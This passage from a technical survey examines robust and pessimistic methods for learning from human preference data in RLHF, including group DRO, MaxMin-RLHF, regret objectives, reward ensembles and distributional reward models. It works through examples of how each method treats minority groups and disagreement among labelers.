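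Their radius is larger than it needs to be for any group whose share $\alpha$ is below one half. A group with share $\alpha$ is always within a chi-squared distance of $1/\alpha-1$, which is smaller than their radius when $\alpha$ is below one half.

| Smallest group to protect | Radius in the paper | Radius that is enough | Smallest group the paper's radius covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 5.9% |
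| 10% | 81 | 9 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 361 | 19 | 0.3% |

A developer who wants to protect groups of at least 10% therefore lets the adversary put all the weight on the worst 1.2% of the data, where mistakes are likely to be concentrated.

In the running example, a radius of 4 is enough to put all the weight on the two people who chose the practical reply. The best reward gap is then zero, whether those two people have different needs or misclicked. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether a method can protect unknown groups and resist false data at the same time.

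The groups this method protects may also differ from the ones a developer has in mind. The worst case is close to the worst group's actual loss when everyone in a group has a similar loss, but much higher when a group that does well on average has a few members who do badly. Suppose that in each of two countries, eight people in ten want consolation and two want a plan. The two countries do equally well on average, but the method treats everyone who wants a plan, from either country, as one neglected group.

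Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with 1,000 crowd workers, who each used a keyboard with autocomplete to copy ten tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English. They then used the workers' ratings to simulate how the user base would change over time. Robust training raised the median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decline for Standard American English. The researchers assigned the dialects, so these figures measure how well the keyboard suited the text, not how well it suited people who speak the dialect.

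Under robust training, workers who copied African-American English were more satisfied than the others. Their comments suggest they valued help with slang more than help with common words. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that the training loss doesn't quite match satisfaction.

### Groups that the developer defines

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) object that divergence balls can guard against distributions that are implausible. They developed group DRO for neural networks, in which the developer defines the groups in advance. Each training example must be labeled with its group, but group labels are not needed when the model is in use.

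Their groups are types of examples on which a shortcut fails. In one dataset of bird photographs, waterbirds mostly appear over water, so a model can learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. Waterbirds on land are a separate group, with 56 of the 4,795 training images. The other two datasets are CelebA, where blond men are rare, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another and words like "never" are a misleading clue. The table shows the accuracy for the worst group, in percent.

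| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal weight for every group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Giving every group equal weight corrects only for differences in group size. Group DRO also adjusts for how difficult each group is, which probably explains its advantage on MultiNLI, where equal weights did worse than ordinary training.

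These gains required strong regularization, meaning limits on how closely the model fits the training data. A large network can memorize every example, which brings the training loss of every group near zero and leaves group DRO with no worst group to prioritize. On CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. Sagawa and colleagues also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a constant they tune, because models memorize small groups more easily. Adding this term raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

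Every photograph in these experiments has a correct answer, so a good model could bring every group's loss close to zero. If one group's loss stays high, the model is performing poorly on that group. With preference labels, a group's loss can also stay high because its members disagree with one another, and no model can then predict all their choices.

### Five countries in GR-DPO

GR-DPO applies group DRO to the DPO loss. With $N$ comparisons in total and $N_g$ from group $g$, the algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues repeats three steps:

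1. It draws a comparison at random from all the data and computes its loss $\ell$.
2. It multiplies the weight $\alpha_g$ of that comparison's group by $e^{\eta\,\ell N/N_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. It updates the policy on the comparison, with a step proportional to $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for how rarely the algorithm draws from a small group. The weights depend on accumulated loss, so a small but persistent difference in loss between two groups eventually produces very unequal weights. In the convergence proof, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $N$ divided by the size of the smallest group.

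Because the group is part of the prompt, a sufficiently flexible model can learn the best answers for each group separately. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the ideal policy is the same with or without the worst-case objective. Weighting groups therefore matters only because data, training time and model capacity are limited. The approach also assumes that each user's group is known when the model is deployed.

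The main experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on data from five countries: Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). They prompted the model for the opinion of people in a named country, and it had to reply with the letter of an answer. For each question, they used the country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a randomly chosen other answer as the rejected one.

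This procedure removes all disagreement within a country. An answer that 51% of people chose becomes the preferred response in every comparison, as if everyone had chosen it. This also recreates the situation in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, since each prompt has one correct answer and a perfect model could satisfy all five countries.

Ramesh and colleagues used GR-IPO, a version of the method with a squared loss. Averaged over five runs, it gave the worst-off country a lower loss and a higher accuracy than the same training without group weights. GR-IPO gave more weight to two countries, which they identify only as groups 2 and 5. If the numbers follow the order in which they list the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five countries, so a method that gives more weight to small groups would have reduced its influence. Both countries had the lowest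 accuracy before preference training, which the researchers attribute to the underlying language model. The experiment is evidence that group weights help when some countries' majority opinions are harder for a model to predict. It did not test whether the weights help people who disagree with their country's majority.

### Groups inferred from people's choices

MaxMin-RLHF needs a record of which labeler gave each label, but not of which group each labeler belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups, and Chakraborty and colleagues train one reward model per group by alternating two steps. They assign each labeler to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together, then retrain each reward model on the choices of the labelers assigned to it. They train a single policy once the assignments settle. At each update, they find the group for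 which the current policy has the lowest reward, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and improve the policy for that group.

Protecting the worst-off group assumes that every labeler belongs entirely to one group and has answered enough questions to reveal which. Careless labelers are assigned to a group too. Someone who answers at random fits best with the reward model that has the smallest reward gaps, because a model with large gaps assigns very low probabilities to half of that person's answers. With a gap of 0.41, the average loss on random answers is 0.71, and with a gap of 2.94 it is 1.52. Careless labelers therefore tend to end up in the group with the weakest preferences and make its preferences look weaker still.

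Chakraborty and colleagues motivate MaxMin-RLHF with what they call an impossibility result. It extends their lower bound on the pooled reward's error to the model trained on that reward, which scores lower under a distinctive group's own reward than a model trained for that group alone. This is a good reason to expect pooled training to neglect distinctive minorities, but a weaker argument for maximizing the lowest reward. When two groups have different ideal models, any single model that doesn't know who is asking, including the one MaxMin-RLHF trains, must fall short for at least one of them.

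In the first MaxMin-RLHF experiment, 80% of the simulated labels favored positive film reviews and 20% favored short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. The two preferences are compatible, unlike those of people who want opposite replies to the same question.

The larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and 60 labelers simulated by GPT-4 with instructions to prefer particular styles. The algorithm assigned every labeler to the correct group by its fourth round. As the ratio of the larger group to the smaller rose to ten to one, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70.4% to 42.0%, which is below chance.

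MaxMin-RLHF also had higher win rates than ordinary RLHF when both trained on groups of equal size, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points in six comparisons. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points. The paper's larger gains come from comparing ordinary RLHF trained on unequal groups with a MaxMin-RLHF model apparently trained on equal ones, so they don't show how MaxMin-RLHF performs when the worst-off group is also small.

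### When the worst-off group supplies few labels

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in tests that MaxMin-RLHF serves a minority group poorly when that group supplies less than about 20% of the data. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels, and its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels. A reward model trained on 1% of the labels therefore has about ten times the error it would have with all of them. The policy may be optimizing for the right group but with a poor estimate of what that group wants.

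Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that the groups value some of the same things. It learns shared traits from everyone's labels and treats each group's reward as a weighted mixture of them. The researchers tested it with simulated groups whose membership was known. In film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In school mathematics, the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed explanations, and both groups gave 20% weight to a correct answer. The table shows the minority's average score. For comparison, a model trained with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

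| Minority's share of labels | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The results on reviews support the explanation, since MaxMin-RLHF improves steadily as the minority supplies more labels. The mathematics results are less clear. MaxMin-RLHF does worse with 5% minority labels than with 1%, and outscores SharedRep-RLHF only from 15% on. SharedRep-RLHF scores lower with 20% than with 1%, which a shortage of labels can't explain.

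Mukherjee and colleagues overstate their theoretical result when they claim that the error for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows. Under that bound, the method could learn the tastes of a group that had supplied no labels. Everyone's labels help estimate the shared traits, but only a group's own labels can show how it weighs them.

### A high loss can mean disagreement

Group DRO treats the group with the highest loss as the worst off. Suppose one group of labelers splits 95 to 5 between two replies and another splits 60 to 40. A model that predicts each group's choices perfectly assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, and its average losses are

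$$-0.95\log0.95-0.05\log0.05\approx0.20\qquad\text{and}\qquad-0.6\log0.6-0.4\log0.4\approx0.67$$

No model can have a lower loss for either group. GR-DPO still responds to the difference by increasing the second group's weight, as it would if the model were neglecting that group. With a step size of 0.01, the second group's weight is a hundred times the first's after about 970 updates, and the ratio keeps growing.

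The first group can suffer as a result. The highest loss stays at 0.67 as long as the first group's loss is no higher, so the probability of that group's preferred reply can fall from 0.95 to about 0.51. The worst-group objective therefore gives the same score to a model that represents the first group perfectly and one that has learned almost nothing about it. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a compromise objective that mixes the average loss with the worst group's loss. If both count equally, the first group keeps at least a quarter of the weight, so the model keeps learning its preferences.

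In some of their simulations, GR-IPO had a lower loss for the worst group than ordinary training did, but it chose responses that gave the worst group less reward. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, and GR-DPO did not have the problem. A developer who monitored only the loss would have chosen the model that served the worst-off group less well.

### Rewards without a common scale

MaxMin-RLHF compares groups by reward instead of loss, which creates two other problems. First, the size of a Bradley-Terry reward gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. The gaps for the two groups above are $\log 19\approx2.94$ and $\log 1.5\approx0.41$. Nearly everyone in the first group may slightly prefer the same reply, while the second group may be split because its members have strong and opposite convictions. Treating 2.94 and 0.41 as amounts of well-being would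 then get wrong which group has more at stake.

The other problem is that only differences in reward have meaning, so each group's zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards leaves those differences unchanged but can change which group has the lowest reward. The published MaxMin-RLHF algorithm has no step that fixes the zero.

Suppose the first group prefers the consoling reply 95 to 5, the second prefers the practical one 60 to 40, and one model must answer both groups without knowing which is asking. The table shows how often the model gives the consoling reply when it maximizes the lower of the two groups' average rewards, with no penalty for differing from the reference model.

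| Reply with a reward of zero | First group's rewards (consoling, practical) | Second group's rewards (consoling, practical) | Consoling replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's less preferred reply | 2.94, 0 | 0, 0.41 | 12% |
| Neither, with zero halfway between them | 1.47, −1.47 | −0.20, 0.20 | 50% |
| Each group's preferred reply | 0, −2.94 | −0.41, 0 | 88% |

All three rows fit the labels equally well. A developer who doesn't choose the zero deliberately leaves the choice to accidents of training.

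Mukherjee and colleagues claim in a lemma that the group with the lowest reward is always the one whose ideal model, considered for that group alone, spreads its probability most evenly over possible responses. This can't be true for arbitrary rewards, because adding a constant to one group's rewards changes its place in the ranking but not its ideal model. Where the claim holds, the worst-off group is the one with the least decided preferences, so a group with firm and consistent tastes would never receive protection.

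Even then, finding the least decided group can take a lot of data. By their estimate, the number of comparisons sufficient to identify it grows with the inverse fourth power of the difference between the two least decided groups, at least when that difference is large. In that range, halving the difference multiplies this number by 16.

### Subtracting the loss that no model can avoid

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss attainable for that group. The regret of a model $f$ on a distribution $P$ is

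$$\text{Regret}_P(f)=R_P(f)-\min_{f'}R_P(f')$$

where $R_P(f)$ is the expected loss and $f'$ ranges over all the models the developer could train. The method then minimizes the highest regret instead of the highest loss. Other researchers apply regret to distributions of reward functions, but here it concerns losses.

Their simplest example involves guessing a distribution's average. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5. The only guesses allowed are 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows the expected squared errors.

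| Guess | Constant distribution | Coin-flip distribution | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO gives 0.6, which slightly reduces the highest loss, although most of that loss comes from the unavoidable randomness of a coin flip. Minimizing regret gives 0.3, a reasonable guess for both distributions.

Preferences can produce the same pattern. Suppose both groups now prefer the consoling reply, one by 95 to 5 and the other by 60 to 40, and the model must fit both with one reward gap. The table compares three objectives for groups of equal size.

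| Objective | Reward gap | Regret of the 95-to-5 group | Regret of the 60-to-40 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 1.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Lowest worst-group regret | 1.36 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Group DRO fits the divided group perfectly at the expense of the other one, while the regret objective treats them equally.

Agarwal and Zhang optimize regret with an algorithm like the one behind GR-DPO, except that a group's weight grows with its regret. The developer must first train a separate model for each group to estimate its lowest attainable loss. This estimate is unreliable when models can memorize. If each pair has only one label, a large language model can bring the training loss close to zero even for a group that splits 60 to 40. The developer would then subtract almost nothing from the group's loss, and the method would behave like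 group DRO. Held-out labels give a more reliable estimate, but a small group has few labels to hold out.

Small groups remain difficult partly because the general guarantee contains an error term that, for separate groups, shrinks as one over the square root of the smallest group's number of labels. Agarwal and Zhang also propose dividing each group's regret by a measure of how uncertain its estimate is, so that one hard-to-estimate group does not weaken the guarantee for all the others. With groups of 8% and 92%, this makes a given amount of regret in the small group count less than a third as much as in the large one. Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment instead raises the loss of small groups, so that training gives them more weight. Both adjustments respond to a shortage of labels, and a developer has to decide whether that shortage is a reason to trust a small group's results less or to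 give the group more weight.

Regret also depends on options that nobody would use. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model has a loss of 0.5 for the first group and 0.9 for the second. An alternative has a loss slightly above 0.5 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. Most people would choose the alternative, as DRO does. The regret objective would too if these were the only two models. But it picks the first model once a third is available that is perfect for the first group and useless for the second, with losses of 0 and 1. The third model lowers the first group's best attainable loss to zero, so the largest regret for any group is 0.5 under the first model and slightly more under the alternative.

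Finally, subtracting the lowest attainable loss treats disagreement within a group as unavoidable, but which disagreements fall within a group depends on where the developer draws its boundary. In the group that splits 60 to 40, the 40% may be people who always want the practical reply. A model that gives the consoling reply a probability of 0.6 has no regret for the group as a whole. If the developer records those people as a separate group, the same model has a regret of 0.92 for them.

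## What does a pessimistic reward model assume about the people behind the data?

Unlike group-robust methods, a pessimistic reward model doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. It lowers the estimated reward of a response where the comparisons leave that estimate uncertain, so that training doesn't favor responses whose high scores may be mistakes. The penalties still depend on how people chose the prompts and recruited the labelers, and the statistical analysis usually assumes that all the labelers judged by the same standard.

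### A penalty for responses that labelers rarely compared

Zhu and colleagues write the reward as $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and the response. For a language model, these usually come from the network with its last layer removed. Their method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, fits parameters $\hat\theta$ to the recorded choices and guards against the worst case in a confidence set around them. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and wide where they rarely did. If $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, the matrix $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ records this. The worst case over the ellipsoid is then

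$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top u-f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}u\big\|,\qquad u=\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))]-v$$

Here $u$ is the average difference between the policy's responses and a baseline $v$, $f$ is the size of the ellipsoid, which shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant.

The labels enter this formula only through $\hat\theta$, so the penalty is the same whether ten people agree about a pair or split five to five. In DPO-PRO, by contrast, the allowed shift depends on how evenly people split, not on how many voted.

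The penalty also depends on the baseline, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Typical responses then get almost no penalty, while unusual ones are penalized unless enough comparisons support them.

Suppose the penalty is $1/\sqrt n$ for a reply that labelers have compared $n$ times. A stressed user who works nights could get a general consoling reply, with a reward estimated at 0.6 from 100 comparisons, or advice about changing shifts, with a reward estimated at 0.9 from 4 comparisons. The consoling reply scores $0.6-0.1=0.5$ and the advice scores $0.9-0.5=0.4$, so the pessimistic model ranks the consoling reply higher. Three more comparisons with the same average result would raise the advice's score to 0.52 and reverse the ranking.

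Caution is reasonable here, because a reward estimated from four comparisons can easily be too high. But the advice has few comparisons only because the developer collected few prompts from people who work nights. The choice of prompts and labelers therefore also determined which replies would look risky.

This worst case is hard to compute exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as a substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. Ordinary RLHF is therefore already somewhat pessimistic, but it measures how well the data cover a response by how likely the reference model is to write it.

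### One reward behind every label

The guarantee of Zhu and colleagues says that the policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They also construct a problem with four responses where plain maximum likelihood falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- One set of parameters $\theta$ describes what everyone wants.
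- The reward is linear in the known features, so the true reward is in the model class.
- Each label is an independent Bradley-Terry draw.
- The comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses.

If the features don't record whether advice suits a night worker, the reward model treats the shift advice like any other practical reply and uses comparisons of those replies as evidence about it. The penalty on the shift advice is then small, even if nobody who works nights has judged anything like it.

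Comparisons aren't independent when a few people supply many of them, so a penalty that counts comparisons instead of people can choose the wrong reply. Suppose the 100 comparisons for the consoling reply came from five labelers who gave 20 each, with a correlation of 0.2 between two judgments by the same person. The standard correction for clustered samples divides 100 by $1+19\times0.2=4.8$, which makes them equivalent to about 21 independent comparisons. If the four comparisons for the shift advice came from different people, the shift advice now wins with a score of 0.4, because the consoling reply's score falls to 0.38.

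Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, relax the first assumption slightly. Labelers share one reward function but differ in what the researchers call rationality. A labeler with characteristics $x$, such as age or gender, prefers one response to another with probability

$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,[r(y_1)-r(y_2)]\big)$$

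where $s(x)$ is the labeler's rationality. The method estimates $r$ and $s$ together, computes a lower confidence bound for the reward of each candidate response, and picks the candidate with the highest bound. Liu and colleagues interpret a value of $s(x)$ at or below zero as non-expert or even adversarial behavior.

That interpretation is risky when tastes differ by age, because the method can only represent opposed tastes as bad judgment. If the two people who chose the practical reply are older than the other eight, the model can fit their votes by giving older people a negative $s(x)$. Each vote by an older person for a practical reply then raises the estimated reward of the consoling alternative.

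### Several reward models in place of an ellipsoid

Large neural networks have no convenient ellipsoid to use as the ambiguity set, so researchers often use a short list of reward models instead. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) measures the policy's gain in reward over the reference model under each reward model in such a list, then maximizes the lowest gain minus the KL penalty. Using gains cancels the arbitrary zero point of each reward function, which MaxMin-RLHF does not fix when it takes the worst case over groups.

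The list of candidate reward functions needs to include a good approximation of the true reward, but it shouldn't be longer than necessary. If the candidates vary too much, every change to the policy will score worse under at least one of them, and the policy will stay close to the reference model.

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts. They relabeled the comparisons with a reward model that served as the truth and selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They trained five reward models for the list on subsets with different shares of wins for longer summaries. They report that pessimistic distillation did clearly better than DPO when the data were biased and about as well when they weren't. They knew about this bias and built the list to vary along it. A bias that all five models shared would not have affected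 the worst case.

The list can also represent people with opposed tastes, but the theorem behind the algorithm fails in that case. According to the theorem, the best policy for the worst case is whichever reward model's ideal policy is closest to the reference model. Suppose one reward model gives the consoling reply a reward of 1 and the practical reply 0, and another does the reverse. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives each reply half the time, staying at the reference scores 0 on the worst-case objective. The ideal policy for either reward model scores −0.34, because it does worse than the reference under the other reward model. The theorem would hold if the set also included every mixture of the two. The algorithm matches whichever reward model is easiest to match, with a pull toward the reference, so it would favor one of the two groups instead of staying neutral.

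PET, short for pessimistic reward fine-tuning, searches for the worst case by training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeat these steps:

1. A language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks its favorite.
2. Training lowers the favorite's reward relative to that of a response from the reference policy.
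3. The same update includes the usual loss on the recorded comparisons, so that the reward model keeps predicting the labels.

A response therefore keeps a high reward only if lowering it would make the recorded labels harder to explain. The PET experiments used the summarization task and models with 1 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which an automated judge preferred the trained policy's summary to a human-written one.

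| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| PET | 36.0 | 40.8 |

PET makes the KL penalty unnecessary, which is good evidence that it removes many false high scores. But it hardly improves the best win rate, which was 40.8% with PET and 40.2% with ordinary training and the penalty. PET helped more when the developer sampled 64 responses and used the one with the highest reward, raising the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

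On a task of writing positive film reviews, PET reached 98.3% and DPO reached 95.0%. The same model supplied the preference labels and graded the results, so one true reward existed by construction. The theory also assumes one true reward, along with Bradley-Terry labels and adequate coverage. With real people, PET would probably lower the score of a style that only a small group likes, if few labels support it.

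An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same task, usually with different random starting points or samples of the data. Developers can score a reply by the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, cite earlier evidence that ensemble members can share the same failures. If nine labelers in ten miss a factual error, every model trained on their labels is likely to reward it. The models then give similar scores, so the variance is small and the wrong reply gets almost no penalty.

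### One formula for ignorance and disagreement

Hahami and colleagues show that the three ensemble rules are versions of one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with distribution $p$, and let an adversary replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$ at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

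The effective reward $\tilde r$ approaches the average for large $\beta$ and the lowest possible reward for small $\beta$. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Hahami and colleagues recommend setting $\beta$ to the value already used in the KL penalty on the policy, so the developer has nothing extra to tune. They acknowledge that the two numbers play different roles and need not be equal. For the same labelers, the pessimism penalty is five times the variance at $\beta=0.1$ and half the variance at $\beta=1$.

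The sign of the uncertainty term is also a choice. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives $\mu+\sigma^2/2\beta$, which rewards uncertainty. Dr. DPO and KLDPO differ by a sign in the same way.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect response a high reward while two give it a low one. If those rewards are 1 and 0, the average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. The effective reward is then 0.70 at $\beta=1$ and 0.16 at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 0.72 and 0 from the normal approximation. A bland response that all ten models score at 0.5 would lose to the suspect response at $\beta=1$ but beat it at $\beta=0.1$.

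If ten reward models produced these scores, the variance measures uncertainty about the reply's quality. The two low scores may reflect a real problem, and more labels could settle whether they do. Hahami and colleagues say that $\sigma^2$ should track this kind of uncertainty. But the same scores could come from ten people, eight satisfied by the consoling reply and two not. More labels would then leave the variance at 0.16, and the formula would keep penalizing the reply because people disagree about it.

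In that case, switching to the bland reply raises the satisfaction of the two from 0 to 0.5 and lowers that of the eight from 1 to 0.5. A penalty on disagreement can therefore protect a minority from a reply it dislikes, but it can also rule out a reply the minority loves. Suppose the two score a detailed plan at 1 and the eight score it at 0.4. The plan's average is 0.52, slightly above the bland reply's 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$ its effective reward is 0.42, so the bland reply wins, although nobody scored the plan below 0.4. The normal approximation gives an effective reward of only 0.23, because it penalizes variance from scores above the average as well as below it.

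### Penalizing contested answers on purpose

In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately apply the formula to disagreement. Their method leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes several candidate answers, raters score each one, and DARC returns the candidate with the highest effective reward. A variant called DARC-ε returns the least contested candidate among those whose effective reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

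Zou and colleagues distinguish two reasons for penalizing a spread in ratings. The first is uncertainty about the average, which is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt n$ and so shrinks as the number of raters $n$ grows. The second is aversion to disagreement, which gives a penalty of about $\sigma^2/2\beta$ regardless of the number of raters. The table compares the two penalties for a reply that eight people in ten score at 1 and the others at 0, with $\beta=1$ and an uncertainty penalty of one standard error.

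| Raters | Penalty for uncertainty about the average | Penalty for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

A developer who only wants to guard against a small sample should let the penalty disappear as ratings accumulate. Keeping the penalty means preferring a less popular answer when people agree about it more.

Human raters gave an average score of 7.56 to candidates chosen for the highest estimated average, and 8.08 to those chosen by DARC-ε. The standard deviation between raters fell from 0.67 to 0.55. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, the average rose from 7.62 to 8.34 in one table, a gain of 0.72, but another table lists a gain of 1.04 for what appears to be the same fifth.

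The higher average is surprising, because a rule that accepts less popular answers should lower it. The estimated averages were probably rough, and most likely to be too high for contested candidates. If so, the penalty helped by correcting for errors in the estimates. When a reward model both selected and graded the answers, the average fell slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46 on one benchmark, as one would expect from a real trade-off.

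Most developers don't have several ratings for every candidate answer. DARC can instead reword each answer a few times and measure how much a reward model's score changes. This measure had a correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after accounting for average reward and length. Zou and colleagues call the measure a screening signal and warn that its performance may be uneven if the reward model has biases specific to one population. For example, a reward model trained on labels from one country could give every rewording the same score even when people in another country disagree about the answer.

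### Learning a distribution of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, tries to learn from ordinary comparisons how much hidden context affects each response. One version gives every response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. If a labeler prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

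where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers stress that $\sigma$ doesn't measure uncertainty from limited data, so it need not shrink with more comparisons.

The spread $\sigma$ may not measure disagreement between people either. Hidden context includes a labeler's random errors, so a response that is hard to judge can have a large $\sigma$ even if everyone has the same taste. The votes on one pair also determine only the formula's ratio of the difference in means to the spread. Separating the two depends on the model's assumption that the pattern across many pairs follows its normal distributions.

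The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH dataset, where labelers chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input didn't include which question the labeler had answered. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and recorded how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. The cautious versions use the lowest percentile of the reward distribution, and the categorical model replaces the normal distribution with a list of possible rewards. All figures are in percent.

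| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean and variance | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Caution works well here because the contested replies are helpful but dangerous, and avoiding them is the right decision. The hidden context was the question labelers had to answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about groups with different needs.

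Another example in the same paper shows how caution can hurt a minority. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. Suppose that including the information is worth −0.1 to 80% of students and 1 to the other 20%, compared with leaving it out. The average is 0.12, but the lowest percentile is −0.1, so a cautious reward model gives a higher score to the response without the information.

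Like the worst case over groups, this result depends on an arbitrary choice of which reply is assigned a value of zero, here the one without the information. If the reply with the information is assigned zero instead, leaving the information out is worth 0.1 to most students and −1 to the others. The lowest percentile is then −1, so the cautious model includes the information. The choice made by the effective-reward formula also reverses at $\beta=0.1$. A developer therefore has to decide which outcome counts as a loss before choosing a cautious model.

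### Less caution through regret

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes comparing a policy with the best alternative under the same reward function. For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the learned reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability. An adversary may change the rewards by a total of at most $\delta$. Ordinary worst-case optimization maximizes

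$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i$$

because the adversary takes the whole budget away from the most likely response. The penalty doesn't depend on which response that is, so the policy can protect itself by spreading probability over good and bad responses alike.

The regret objective, called DRRO for distributionally robust regret optimization, minimizes

$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

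The adversary now maximizes regret by adding the whole budget to the reward of one response, typically one with a high learned reward and a low probability under the policy. The table shows the best policies for three replies to the stressed worker at $\delta=2$.

| Reply | Learned reward | Probability under worst-case reward | Probability under worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consoling | 1 | 33% | 53% |
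| Practical | 0.8 | 33% | 43% |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 33% | 3% |

The average learned reward is 0.60 when optimizing worst-case reward and 0.88 when optimizing worst-case regret, as DRRO does. If the learned reward ranks all responses correctly, DRRO's true reward is provably at least as high as that from optimizing worst-case reward. But as $\delta$ grows without limit, DRRO also approaches equal probabilities for all responses.

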